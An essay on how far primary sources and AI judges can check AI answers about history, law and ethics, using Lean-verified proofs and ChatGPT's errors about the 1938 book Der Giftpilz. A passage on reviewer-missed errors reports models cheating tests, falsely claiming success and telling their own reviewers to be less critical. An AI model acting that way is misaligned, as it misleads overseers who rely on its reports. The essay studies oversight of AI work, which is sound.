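# Primary sources as a check on AI judgement in history, law, textual scholarship and ethics

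## What a document can check and what it leaves to judgement

Large language models now write mathematical proofs and answer questions about history, law, old texts and ethics. A computer program can often check a proof, but someone has to check an account of a war or a reading of a statute against the primary sources. A primary source is a document or object from the time, authority or author in question, such as a diary, a court judgment or a manuscript. With the right one, a reader can expose an invented quotation or a wrong date in minutes. The source is much less help in choosing between two accounts that both get the quotations and dates right.

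### What a proof checker settles

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, had been open for more than 150 years. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. Alpöge released no paper with it, only a short sketch of the argument, which made no sense to specialists. One of them told Quanta Magazine that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

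That reason was enough. A day later, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians knew that the proof was right but not yet why it worked, and in the same statement the communities looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas.

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. Lean is therefore a mechanical verifier, a procedure that determines whether an answer is right without anyone's judgement. Ground truth is the correct answer itself, where people know it independently of the system they are judging.

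Even a proof checked in Lean requires some human judgement. Lean checks that the proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intend. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so setting a, b and c to zero makes the statement false. Lean still compiles the statement, though it would reject any attempt to prove it. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard found that for around 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw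 "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raise a related problem in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. When an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, it can change the meaning, and the check then covers only the translation. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow, and that the Lean version is not the argument in the paper. They question how much confidence the Lean check gives us in the written text, but their objection does not affect the formal theorem.

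The checking software can fail too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Leonardo de Moura (2026) traces the error to a fault in Lean's kernel, the core program that makes the final check. A week-old version of a second, independent checker also accepted the false proof, because of an unrelated fault. The developers had a fix ready an hour after another researcher isolated the problem. For the Riemann Hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities used several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof.

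So people had to vet one statement carefully and trust a handful of programs, but nobody had to read the other millions of lines. Historians can't check a thesis this way, because they have no formal language in which to state it and no agreed rules that lead step by step from documents to a conclusion. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight and that this one gives them none. Many mathematicians would still rather have the certificate than not. Historians also can't accept a thesis without insight, because a thesis about why something happened is an explanation, and nobody can accept an explanation they don't understand.

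Whether a historical thesis is right is usually an interpretive question, meaning that competent people can read the same sources and disagree. Oversight means checking an AI's work well enough to correct it, train it or decide whether to rely on it, and interpretive questions make this difficult. Where no mechanical verifier exists, developers often use an AI judge, a language model that grades answers or chooses between them. How far to trust an AI judge depends partly on what it has to decide, and a single citation can involve several different decisions.

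### Six checks on a citation

When an AI system cites a source for a claim about the past, a reader can test the citation in six ways, listed here from least to most judgement required.

| Check | Question | Who or what can carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence | Does the source exist? | A program with a catalogue or archive to search |
| 2. Quotation | Is the quotation exact? | A program with a sound transcription |
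| 3. Origin | Does it come from the stated author, date and place? | A program where the records are good; a person where they conflict |
| 4. Support | Does the passage support the claim? | An AI judge can attempt it; a careful reader can often settle it |
| 5. Reliability | Is the passage reliable, and representative of the other evidence? | An AI judge can attempt it; experts may differ |
| 6. Interpretation | Is this the best available interpretation? | No agreed answer, so nothing to score a judge against |

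The first three checks compare one record with another, which a program does well. From the fourth check on, the work requires interpreting what a passage means. Passing an early check is also little evidence that a source will pass the later ones. For example, an exact quotation from a forged diary passes the first two.

### A children's book from 1938

*Der Giftpilz* ("The Poisonous Mushroom") is an antisemitic children's book published in Nazi Germany in 1938. In *The Presence of Absence*, a post for the Royal Historical Society, the University of Leeds historian Lorna Waddington (2026) describes what happened when she asked ChatGPT exactly when that year it came out. The date mattered to her because where the book falls among the events of 1938 affects how historians read it. Germany annexed Austria in March (the Anschluss), governments met at Evian in July to discuss Jewish refugees,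 and the Nazis carried out a pogrom against Jews across the country in November.

ChatGPT's first answer named Julius Streicher as the author, but he was the book's publisher, and Ernst Hiemer wrote it. After Waddington pointed this out, the system corrected the name and directed her to a mention of the book in the diary of Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. She checked, and the entry was real. In a later session, ChatGPT's answer was that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In a third, the system linked to a "scholarly resource" that was a neo-Nazi edition. Waddington does not say which versions of ChatGPT she used or how many sessions went well, so her account doesn't show how often such errors happen. It is still a good illustration because the errors belong at different places in the table.

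A program that checks whether sources exist would have passed the link, which led to a real file on the Internet Archive, a large digital library. It would have passed the diary entry as well. The later denial, "Goebbels never mentioned it", is much harder to check because it gives no source to look up. A single genuine entry refutes it, and Waddington already had one from the earlier session. A student who started with the later session would have had to search the whole diary, and even finding nothing would not have proved much. Fröhlich (1987), in *Joseph Goebbels und sein Tagebuch*, estimated that Goebbels filled at least 22 notebooks by hand up to July 1941, with nearly 5,000 entries. Researchers had found 3,545 of them by 1987.

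The entry that Waddington checked was probably the one for 29 May 1938, although she gives no date. Calvin University's *Der Giftpilz*, a page in its archive of German propaganda, gives it in English: "Streicher has published a new children's book. Terrible stuff." Goebbels then asks why Hitler puts up with it. A program can compare a quotation with that page letter by letter, but this checks the quotation only against a translation. The translation depends on a German transcription of handwriting that Fröhlich calls steep, narrow and hard to read, and which took long work to decipher. If an editor misread a word, every later automatic comparison would confirm the misreading. Quotations from the children's book carry a similar risk. According to Calvin University, the book exists in at least two versions, and the second has shorter stories, so a sentence quoted exactly from one version may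 be missing from the other.

Naming Streicher as the author was a failure of origin. A Berlin library's catalogue lists Hiemer as the author of *Der Giftpilz* (Nuremberg, 1938) and Philipp Rupprecht as the illustrator. Any program or student with access to that record could have caught the mistake. Waddington concludes that "the failures are visible only to the people who least need the tool," which seems too strong for this error but fits the denied diary entry much better.

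Other records would have misled the same program. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Pages from the Antisemitic Children's Book The Poisonous Mushroom* lists "Ernst Heimer" (a misspelling), Rupprecht and Streicher together under the heading "Author / Creator", and the museum's description calls Rupprecht the author. The program would accept ChatGPT's wrong answer if it checked that entry. It would reject the answer if it instead checked Harvard Law School's *Extracts from a children's book, about recognizing Jews, escaping from them*, a record from the Nuremberg trials whose full title credits the "fables" to Ernst Hiemer. Only a person, or at least something that can weigh one record against another, would see that the museum's heading merges a writer, an illustrator and a publisher.

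The neo-Nazi edition also belongs under origin. Waddington recognised it only when she opened the file and found a preface honouring the publisher as a martyr. She could not have told from the web address, because the Internet Archive holds all sorts of material. Google's Gemini made a cruder misattribution in another of her tests. When she asked it for a source analysis of a passage from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, it credited the passage to *The Future of War* by the British military writer Liddell Hart, dated it to 1932 and supplied a plausible historical context to match. A text search of *Mein Kampf* would have exposed the error.

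The fourth check, whether the entry of 29 May supports the claim that Goebbels mentioned *Der Giftpilz*, is the first that requires the reader to reason. Goebbels writes of "a new children's book" by Streicher but does not name it, so a word search for the title would miss the entry, and a strict grader might reject the citation. But *Toxic Reading* (2025), a chapter on *Der Giftpilz*, counts it as the second children's reader from Streicher's firm, after one by Elvira Bauer. It came out in 1938, so the new book Goebbels mentioned in May of that year is very likely this one. An AI judge that had the entry and the list of publications could attempt the same inference, and a human reader could follow it and object.

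If the identification is right, the entry also partly answers Waddington's original question. The book was out by 29 May, before the Evian Conference and well before the pogrom. It is still unclear whether the book came out before or after the annexation of Austria on 12 March. "New" suggests it had been out for only a few weeks, but Goebbels may have been slow to notice it.

An AI system can also get this check wrong with the right source in front of it. When Waddington had one describe an antisemitic German election poster, it identified a group of figures as idealised "Aryans". The figures were caricatures of Jewish politicians, and the poster's whole argument depends on the difference.

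The reliability of a diary passage depends on what a historian wants to use it for and which version of the diary it comes from. In 1934 Goebbels published a version that he had edited himself. Hermann, in *„In 2 Tagen wurde Geschichte gemacht“*, a study of the diaries as evidence, notes that prosecutors at Nuremberg confronted the former vice-chancellor Franz von Papen with an extract from it in 1946, when people treated it as the original. The 1938 entry was written after that version was published, so it doesn't have this problem. Its scornful remark about the book is decent evidence of what Goebbels thought that day, but poor evidence of what the regime wanted. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum reports four editions and 40,000 copies, Nazi publishing houses had Rupprecht paint large murals from the book for exhibitions in banks and community halls, and schools sometimes used it. An AI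 judge could assemble these facts if someone gave it more to read than the diary entry, but two historians might differ on how much weight each fact deserves.

The documents leave open Waddington's underlying question of how the book fits into the radicalisation of 1938. *Toxic Reading* places it alongside the annexation of Austria, the Munich Agreement of September and the November pogrom, as part of a sweeping change towards state-sponsored violence. The same evidence also allows the book to be read as one more product of a publisher who had put out similar material for years and whom the propaganda minister found embarrassing. Hiemer had worked for Streicher since the early 1920s, the firm had already published one such reader, and the museum points out that the stories follow a tradition already established in Nazi textbooks. The dates rule out some readings, since a book that was out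 in May cannot have been a response to the pogrom, but they do not show whether it was an escalation or more of the same. No archived document settles the question, so nobody has a ground truth against which to score an AI's answer or an AI judge's opinion of that answer.

All six checks start from something an answer contains, so they don't directly test for what it leaves out. In June 2025 Waddington asked four leading models to explain effective forest management. All four left out Indigenous practices, although mainstream environmental research documents them extensively. She repeated the question on a newer model in March 2026 and got the same result. Every citation in such an answer could pass the first four checks. The fifth, which covers the other evidence, is the first that might reveal the gap, but only if the person doing it already knows what other evidence exists or goes to find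 out.

### Groundedness and truth

A common remedy for unreliable answers is grounding, which requires each claim to rest on an identified passage that others can look up. Grounding makes the fourth check possible. This check tests whether the cited source supports the claim, a property called groundedness that is easy to mistake for truth.

The children's book shows that being grounded in a source is different from being true. A second record from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, *Page from the anti-Semitic German children's book, "Der Giftpilz" (The Poisonous Mushroom)*, lists the date of creation as 1935. If an AI system dates the book to 1935 and cites this record, the claim is grounded, because anyone who follows the citation will find that year. But the claim is false, as the Berlin catalogue, the Nuremberg trial record and the museum's other page all give 1938. If the system dates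 the book to 1938 and cites the same record, the claim is true but ungrounded. This is a misgrounded citation, meaning that the source is real but does not support the claim.

A grader given only the answer and the cited page will pass the first claim and fail the second. Both verdicts are correct about groundedness, but someone who takes them as verdicts on truth will end up with the wrong date and need a second source to catch the mistake. Groundedness and truth hardly differ in Lean, because mathematicians count a statement as proved if it follows from the axioms by valid steps. With documents, they can differ even when the source is primary. An AI system could quote a passage from Goebbels's 1934 book word for word, with the right page number, even though Goebbels had altered that passage before he published it.

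## Arguments for trusting automated evaluation only where answers can be verified

A correct verdict on groundedness can still leave someone with a false belief, so people who use AI judges need a rule for when to rely on them. The most cautious rule is to accept automated evaluation only where a program can verify the answer. Its defenders often conflate the claim that AI systems learn more easily on tasks with such answers (the training claim) with the claim that people should rely on an AI judge only for those tasks (the trust claim).

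Either claim could be true without the other. If developers struggled for years to train a good judge of historical arguments and then succeeded, the training claim would be true and the trust claim false. The reverse would be true if training was easy but the model had only learned what its graders like.

### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei starts from tasks that are much easier to check than to do, such as solving a sudoku. His "verifier's law" is that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and he predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He has in mind reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. Quick, accurate scoring allows many useful corrections.

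Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on. The table shows how they apply to one of the two readings of *Der Giftpilz*, that the book was part of an escalation towards state violence in 1938.

| Condition | What it requires | The escalation thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees on what a good answer is | Historians agree that the dates must be right, but can disagree about whether the book was an escalation or more of the same |
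| Fast to verify | A check takes seconds | Confirming the year of publication takes seconds; weighing the thesis takes days or weeks of reading |
| Scalable to verify | Many answers can go through the check at once | A program can compare thousands of quotations at once; a historian reads one argument at a time |
| Low noise | The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the answer | Correct citations are easy to count, but a weak thesis and a strong one can have the same count |
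| Continuous reward | Ranking many answers is easy | Historians can often say which of two arguments is better, though they may not pick the same one |

The thesis fails the first four conditions and partly meets the last. By contrast, Wei observes that nearly all popular benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, meet the first four, and that most miss the last because an answer is simply right or wrong. An AI judge would be fast and could rank any number of essays, but it would not make historians agree, and whether its scores track quality is the question in dispute.

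Wei's examples include tasks that take longer to check than to do, such as writing an essay, where the checker has to verify every statement. But he argues that preparation can make checking easier. Anyone can mark a maths competition with an answer key, and a programmer can check code without reading it if there are enough test cases. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. A list of famous players makes it easier to check an answer to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but the checker still has to look up any name missing from the list.

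Historians can prepare in the same way. With a good index to Goebbels's diary, a student would have needed only a minute to refute ChatGPT's denial that he ever mentioned *Der Giftpilz*. But the index would only work if its compiler had already identified the "new children's book" in the entry of 29 May 1938 as *Der Giftpilz*. Someone still has to make that judgement, but one careful person can make it once for everybody. This greatly reduces the work of checking existence, quotation, origin and support. It doesn't help with interpretation, because an answer key to the escalation question would contain one scholar's reading, and a judge that matched the key would only be reproducing that reading.

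### Whether skill carries over

Even if nobody can train a system directly on interpretive questions, skill might carry over from questions with checkable answers. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training copies of a small model (four billion parameters) on 5,000 prompts each, using the same optimisation method. They varied the prompts (competition maths, questions from many subjects, or open-ended chat) and the reward. In some runs, a verifier compared the final answer with a known one. In others, a reward model trained on human preferences scored the whole answer without being given a correct one.

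Before this training, the model's chat answers had a length-adjusted win rate of 4.3% against reference answers, as judged by an AI. Training on maths with the verifier raised the rate to 29.9%, so some skill carried over. More training of the same kind seemed to add little, since a comparison model trained on 46 times as many verifiable questions, in many subjects, reached 30.3%. Training on chat with the reward model reached 61.2%.

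Skill carried over much better from chat to maths. On a standard maths test, the chat-trained model scored 79.2% and the maths-trained model 79.8%, up from 71.6% before training. The maths-trained model, which was trained with a verifier, kept a small lead on the hardest competition problems. Most of the gain in maths came without a mechanical verifier, so the training claim is too strong if it means that progress requires one. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about correctness from human preferences.

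The verifier's benefit to chat levels off because a verifier usually returns only "right" or "wrong". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of these methods, points out that such rewards capture only a narrow notion of quality. An answer can get full marks from a verifier even if nobody would want to read it.

The experiment's chat scores came from AI judges, so a reader who distrusts AI judges on open-ended questions has to distrust the scores too. Everyday chat is also very different from a dispute among historians. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute make a similar point about writing. AI systems write well, although no program can verify good prose. Bowkis and colleagues think the better explanation is that people can recognise good writing and developers trained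 the systems on feedback about it, rather than that skill carries over from verifiable tasks, as some people believe.

### The argument from error rates

None of this shows whether to trust a judge once somebody has trained it. The argument for the trust claim has three premises:

1. Nobody should rely on a judge without knowing roughly how often it is wrong.
2. To find out how often a judge is wrong, people need correct answers that don't come from the judge.
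3. Interpretive questions have no such answers.

If all three are true, nobody should rely on an AI judge for interpretive questions.

The demand for a known error rate is too strong as it stands, since people trust historians every day without one. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. A reader can assess a physics textbook by working through its claims, or by asking about its peer review and the reputation of the professors who wrote it. Most readers of history books rely on this second kind of evidence.

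There is less of that evidence for an AI system, and some of it is misleading. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect doesn't seem able to invent so much consistent detail. Language models can do so easily. When Gemini misattributed a passage of *Mein Kampf* to Liddell Hart, it also supplied a plausible historical context. If a human author had supplied that context, it would be some evidence that they had read the book. It is very little evidence when it comes from an AI system, so trust has to depend more on a measured error rate.

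Evaluation does need independent answers, but they don't have to come from a mechanical verifier or cover the exact question at hand. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments to see whether reviewers find them with AI help, and keeping recent research results out of a system's training data to test whether people can use the system to reproduce them. Bowkis and colleagues propose questions that only a specialist can judge, with the specialist supplying the answer. Each method uses a withheld answer, which is a known answer hidden from the system or person under test and used for scoring. A historian could test an AI judge the same way by slipping misdated documents and unsupported citations into a set of essays and counting how many it caught. The resulting error rate would apply only to mistakes like the planted ones, and the judge might do much worse on kinds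 that nobody thought to plant.

The premise about interpretive questions holds for some historical disputes but not others. Nobody knows whether the children's book *Der Giftpilz* came out before or after the annexation of Austria, but a dated invoice from the printer could settle the question. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman includes history and philosophy among the subjects on which AI could give much better advice than people now get. He thinks progress is possible because some people already do better than others, for example at forecasting. But forecasts can eventually be checked against events, which isn't possible for a question such as whether *Der Giftpilz* was an escalation.

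Carlsmith suggests a partial solution. Analytic philosophers often agree about which arguments are good even when they disagree about which conclusions are true, so one could score an AI judge on how well it recognises good work. The score would measure how far the judge departs from professional opinion. An editor with 500 submissions might find that very useful, but couldn't use it to decide which of two excellent and incompatible papers was correct.

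So people can't measure how well a judge does on some of the questions they want to use it for. *Can AI do philosophy?*, by Bentham's Bulldog, describes Shulman's plan for dealing with this. Developers would build several very capable AI systems that reason in different ways, some giving more weight to intuition, for example, and others to simplicity. They would test the systems on questions with verifiable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then put the unverifiable questions to whichever did best.

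Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is arguably the most promising plan but sees how it could fail. Success on verifiable questions may mostly depend on finding simple theories that fit the data. In ethics, a system might reason perfectly from the wrong starting intuitions and never discover the mistake. Similarly, in history, a judge could have an excellent record on dates, authorship and the provenance of documents and still have a poor sense of what counts as an escalation.

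Carlsmith describes a way to gather some evidence on this point. If people can mark physics problems of difficulty one and two but not three, they can train a system on the first level and test it on the second, which gives some indication of how it would do on the third. Bowkis and colleagues reply that the last step always goes unmeasured, because nobody can grade the task they care about. Both are right, and the missing step matters more the larger it is. The step is fairly small from a dispute about a book's date that the records settle to one that they leave open. It is very large from dating a book to explaining the radicalisation of a country, and there the trust argument is hard to answer.

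### When checking is harder than doing

Even without an error rate for the judge, people can check each of its verdicts themselves, but this is only practical if checking is easier than producing the work. John Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that the many people who assume checking is easier are generalising from a biased sample. The assumption comes from computer science, where most researchers believe that some problems in a class called NP are much harder to solve than to check. NP contains, roughly, the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so Wentworth argues that it can't show whether checking is easier for other problems.

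His counterexample is computer programs that halt, or eventually stop running. Anyone can write one, since a single instruction to print a word will do, but no general procedure can determine for every program whether it halts.

Commenters on the post raised two good objections. One is that nobody has to accept an arbitrary program. A client who gets a baffling one can send it back and ask for a version that obviously halts. Grounding applies the same policy to documents. A reader who sends back any claim without a cited passage only has to check whether each passage supports its claim, rather than check history in general.

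The other objection is that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out, even if it was hard to find. One commenter who had looked at results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code thought laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once they were explained. An AI critic could therefore find the flaws and a person could confirm them. This works for some historical flaws. Anyone told that the answers Waddington got on forest management left out Indigenous practices can find the missing research in an afternoon. It works less well for a complaint such as "this essay gives too much weight to Goebbels's private scorn", because two historians could also disagree about whether the complaint is right.

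Another commenter pointed out that this leaves a problem unsolved, because a person can confirm a specific fault but can confirm a report of no faults only by going through the whole work. Historical claims have the same asymmetry, as with ChatGPT's denial about the diary. Calling a quotation representative is also a claim about all the evidence the author did not quote. An AI judge's specific objections therefore deserve more trust than its approval, provided that each objection comes with the passage that supports it.

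*Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, compares discovering true statements about a program with checking statements that somebody else has proposed, and treats discovery as the harder job. This may seem to contradict Wentworth, but Wentworth's programmer can write any program at all, while Cousot and colleagues start with a given program, much as a historian starts with a given archive. A language model that has to say something plausible about 1938 has some of the programmer's freedom, since it can pick whichever thesis is easiest to write up and leave the reader to check it.

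### Errors that reviewers miss

How well people can check research also depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith describes three kinds. In "number-go-up" work, the main question is whether some measurement improved. In "normal science", such as biology or physics, researchers have to interpret results, but they can keep correcting their interpretations with experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, typically philosophy and futurism, people think and argue about a question and reach a view, but never get to see the answer. Carlsmith classifies research by how it can be evaluated, so Einstein's theory of relativity, which could be tested with predictions and mathematics, doesn't count as conceptual. He thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating normal science and a weak one in conceptual research, where disagreements are widespread and long-lasting.

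History includes all three kinds of problem. The share of a book's quotations that are exact is a number that can go up. Dating and attribution resemble normal science because a newly found document can refute a proposed date or author, although historians can't run an experiment to produce such a document. The escalation question is conceptual. A single page of a history book may contain all three kinds, so one rule for the whole field would be too crude.

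Bowkis and colleagues add a distinction that matters for any cut-off. They call a task crisp if it has clear criteria of success and fuzzy if it doesn't, so that reasonable experts may disagree, but they also separate fuzzy tasks that are easy to supervise from those that are hard. For example, people reliably recognise a picture of a bus, though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. On hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, human judgement is itself systematically wrong. Deciding whether a diary entry supports a sentence is often easy to supervise, but deciding whether forty documents together support a thesis may be hard.

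They write about alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. They argue that AI systems doing this research could, even without trying to deceive anyone, produce a convincing but badly mistaken assessment that a new system is safe. Several of their reasons for expecting AI errors to be harder to spot than human ones also apply to work with documents.

Developers train systems on human approval, and this optimisation pressure tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they overlook. Once graders start looking up quotations, for instance, training discourages invented quotations but not unrepresentative ones. AI systems also make mistakes that people would not, and reviewers don't know to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that gives a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.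 In history, however, some of these strange errors are easy to spot. Few historians would attribute *Mein Kampf* to a British military writer, and few would miss the error in an AI system's work.

The volume of AI work also makes reviewing harder, because reviewers may feel pressure to get through it quickly. The last reason is that future AI research may depend on arguments no human can follow. This reason seems the least relevant to history, because a historical thesis explains nothing if nobody understands it.

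Much of this is a forecast. Bowkis and colleagues say that many current errors are still fairly easy to catch, though they cite high rates of bad behaviour on hard tasks. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports one researcher's impression, from daily use, that work on hard-to-check tasks often seemed to be going well and later turned out to be much less useful than it had looked. A second copy of the AI gave a reasonable picture when asked to review straightforward work critically. But when the AI launched its own reviewers, it sometimes gave them instructions that made the reviews much less critical. This is one user's experience, with no error rate, but a historian who let a chatbot arrange the review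 of its own work would run a similar risk.

### Adding up correlated evidence

A judge can assess every document correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that each suggest a system is safe. Together the papers make a strong case if they are independent, but a much weaker one if all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption. A reviewer who takes them one at a time may never notice the shared assumption.

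Suppose a historian initially thinks a thesis is as likely to be true as false, and then finds ten newspaper reports, each twice as likely to exist if the thesis were true as if it were false. If the reports are independent, each one doubles the odds, which brings them to 1,024 to 1, or a probability of about 99.9%. If nine of the papers reprinted the tenth, the odds double only once, and the probability is about 67%. An AI judge that checked each report separately would return the same ten correct verdicts in both cases.

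When newspapers copy one another, historians can often trace who copied whom. Dependence is harder to see when it holds among several documents jointly but not between any two of them. A reader can simplify the problem by choosing a few key documents, but the conclusion then depends on that choice. Such dependence also makes it risky to break a big question into small ones for separate checking, a common proposal for supervising AI on hard tasks. Some of the small questions will still need judgement, and somebody has to combine the answers. Bowkis and colleagues still think the method is useful wherever the small questions are easier to judge than the big one, but they note that existing versions have no good way of combining uncertain answers that depend on one another.

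The same caution applies to panels of AI judges. Bentham's Bulldog suggests treating agreement among different AI systems as a sign that they are right. But models trained on much the same data may make the same mistakes, and other researchers have measured such shared errors. In that case, agreement among five judges may be little better evidence than the opinion of one.

Academic disciplines correct their errors without a proof checker, which is probably the best reply to this argument. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that supposedly carried light, and physicists gave it up after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues give this example themselves, but add that correction works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology, where they aren't. Their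 deeper worry about alignment is that a mistaken safety assessment could cause a catastrophe before anybody corrected it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the same institute, describes a general trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a drug to patients directly tests whether it works but may kill them, while a test in a dish is safe but may be misleading.

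Historians usually have more time than lawyers to correct an error. A wrong account of 1938 can do harm, but the documents remain, and another historian can publish a refutation ten years later. In law, somebody can lose a case over a misread statute before anyone notices the mistake. Correction in both fields depends on readers who make different mistakes from one another. If most historians began to ask the same model which interpretation was best, their mistakes would be less varied and so harder to correct.

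### Three candidate rules

The arguments suggest three rules that a historian, a court or an AI developer might adopt.

A strict cut-off would rely on automated evaluation only where a mechanical verifier settles the answer. This rule is easy to apply and doesn't depend on whether skill carries over. In the case of *Der Giftpilz*, a program could confirm little more than that the book exists and that a quotation matches the transcription. That seems too strict, because it rules out asking an AI judge whether a passage supports a claim. Careful readers can often settle that question, so people can measure how often an AI judge gets it wrong, and the argument from error rates gives no reason to ignore the measurement. Taken literally, the rule would also stop a historian from acting on an AI system's view of which archive boxes are worth opening, even though the historian could open them and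 check. The rule doesn't guarantee safety either, since a program that checked authorship against the museum's catalogue heading would have accepted Streicher as the author.

Graded trust means relying on a verdict to the extent that people can check it. It uses measured error rates where they exist, and it can treat a specific, documented objection differently from a general approval. It goes wrong if people average across the parts of a verdict. An essay with nineteen perfect citations and one bad inference may look 95% sound, even if its conclusion depends entirely on that inference. People therefore have to grade each part of the verdict separately, as well as the connection between the parts.

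The advice rule lets an AI judge comment on anything but leaves the decision to a person. It suits interpretive questions, where people already listen to advisers who might be wrong. But the human decision can become a formality. Shulman expects politicians to cite AI advice partly to deflect blame, and a politician who can do that has a strong reason to stop making the decision. He also asks how anyone could trust ChatGPT's advice on regulating the company that made it. On some questions, the person may even have nothing to add. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, expects AI systems to face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them.

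Graded trust and the advice rule are compatible. A historian working on the escalation question could accept a program's report on the quotations with almost no checking. The historian would weigh an AI judge's view of whether each passage supports its claim according to the judge's measured error rate, and would treat its opinion on whether the book was an escalation as that of one more reader whose record on such questions is unknown.

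## What historians, lawyers, textual critics and moral philosophers think sources can settle

What a check against a source can prove depends on the field. In history, a diary is evidence that something happened, while in law, a statute is itself the law. Most medieval manuscripts are copies of copies, and textual critics use them to work out the wording of a lost original. A book of moral philosophy contains arguments, whose quality doesn't depend on who wrote them. Scholars in all four fields were debating what their sources can settle long before anyone wanted to check AI systems against them.

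### Documents as traces of events

Langlois and Seignobos's *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898), a manual that shaped how universities taught historical method, defines documents as the traces of past events. Historians can inspect only the traces, so they have to infer the events from them, and a mistake at any step can ruin the conclusion. The manual compares the historian to a chemist who knows a series of experiments only from a laboratory boy's reports.

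The manual divides the work into external and internal criticism. External criticism deals with whether the text has survived intact, and who wrote it, when and where. Internal criticism deals with what the author meant, and whether the author believed it and had good reason to. Of the six checks on a citation, external criticism roughly covers existence, quotation and origin, and internal criticism covers support and reliability.

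External criticism can refute a claim outright. Saint Bonaventure was born in 1221, so he did not write a poem that bears his name but is in eleventh-century handwriting. Confirming an author is harder than excluding one. In the nineteenth century, the forger Vrain-Lucas supplied signed letters from Cleopatra and Mary Magdalene to the mathematician Michel Chasles, who believed they were genuine. Langlois and Seignobos conclude that even the most precise indication of authorship is never enough on its own.

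Knowing where a document comes from also doesn't settle whether its contents are true. Historians took the word "authentic" from the courts and use it to mean only that they know a document's origin, but readers who hear it tend to believe the contents too. Goebbels altered his diary before publishing it in 1934, yet the published version is authentic in this sense. Langlois and Seignobos therefore want historians to test each statement separately. The record of a sale, for example, includes a date, a place, a seller, a buyer and a price, and any of these could be wrong while the rest are right.

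They also distrust vivid detail, because a storyteller can easily move real details from one person or place to another. People often overlook this and think that nobody could have invented such a detailed story. Carlsmith's detective, who believed an alibi partly because it was so detailed, would have been taking a risk even if the suspect had lacked the imagination to invent the details.

When only one document reports a fact, Langlois and Seignobos allow the historian to write no more than "Thucydides states". They think historians constantly break this rule, with the absurd result that periods with a single surviving writer look the most certain, because nobody contradicts him. Several documents help only if their authors observed the event independently. A hundred copies of one statement count as one observation, as when newspapers reprint each other's reports.

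To judge whether two accounts are independent, they look at how closely the accounts match. Two people who watch the same event never describe it with the same details in the same order, so a perfect match suggests a common source. Accounts that differ in most respects but agree on a few points are better evidence for those points.

Even this strict method relies on knowledge from outside the documents. Langlois and Seignobos point out that no contemporary's account of seeing Pisistratus, who ruled Athens in the sixth century BC, survives, while thousands of "eyewitnesses" declared that they had seen the devil. Historians accept that Pisistratus existed and reject the devil because the devil's existence would conflict with the established sciences. A grader who compares a claim only with the cited passage doesn't use that kind of knowledge, and would have to accept a claim that the devil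 was seen if the passage said so.

### Scissors and paste

The philosopher and archaeologist R. G. Collingwood thought that historians who took this approach were asking the wrong question. *The Idea of History*, published posthumously in 1946, describes "scissors-and-paste history", in which the historian collects other people's statements about a subject, decides which to trust and combines them. Source criticism made historians better at rejecting statements, but they still relied on somebody in the past having stated the answer.

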